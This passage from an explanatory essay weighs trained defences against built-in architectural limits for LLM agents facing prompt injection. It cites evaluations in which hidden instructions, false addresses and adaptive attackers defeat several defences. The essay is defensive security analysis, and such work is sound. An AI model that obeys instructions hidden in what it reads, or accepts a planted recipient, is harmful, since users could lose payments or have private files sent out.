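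Those who want to rely more on training can point to the lost tasks. An agent that completes a quarter or a third of its work may be safe mainly because few people would use it. Training can also help where the built-in limits do nothing, for instance by making the reading model less likely to accept a false address or repeat a hidden instruction in a summary. *INFUSE* (2026) found that only one of the defences added to its main test measurably improved security, and that defence was trained into the model. A CaMeL-style control barely changed the attack success rate, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models.

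That result is weaker evidence than it seems. *INFUSE* tested its own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, and says that its conclusions don't extend to every version of them. Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence that did well, is also one of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Anthropic has better evidence on this point. It reports significant progress in defending its browser agent against an internal attacker that adapts, though a company's own attacker may miss attacks that an outsider would find.

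Built-in limits seem clearly worth their drawbacks for actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments and sending out private files. A failure there can do serious harm, and the user can often name the recipient and the amount in advance. Tallam and Miller suggest light checks for reading public data, a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files, and full checks for anything irreversible.

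The argument is much weaker for open-ended work such as web research, where the agent can't plan its steps before it has read anything. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks", which is a major limitation when users want an agent for such tasks. Open-ended agents have to rely more on training, perhaps with extra reasoning before each action. The developer can still limit the damage from an attack by denying such an agent access to private data or payments.

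As with secret image classifiers, developers can first use the protections that the surrounding system offers, then train the model against the attacks that remain. Even inside CaMeL, a well-trained model would get fewer addresses wrong, so the user would have fewer strange recipients to reject.
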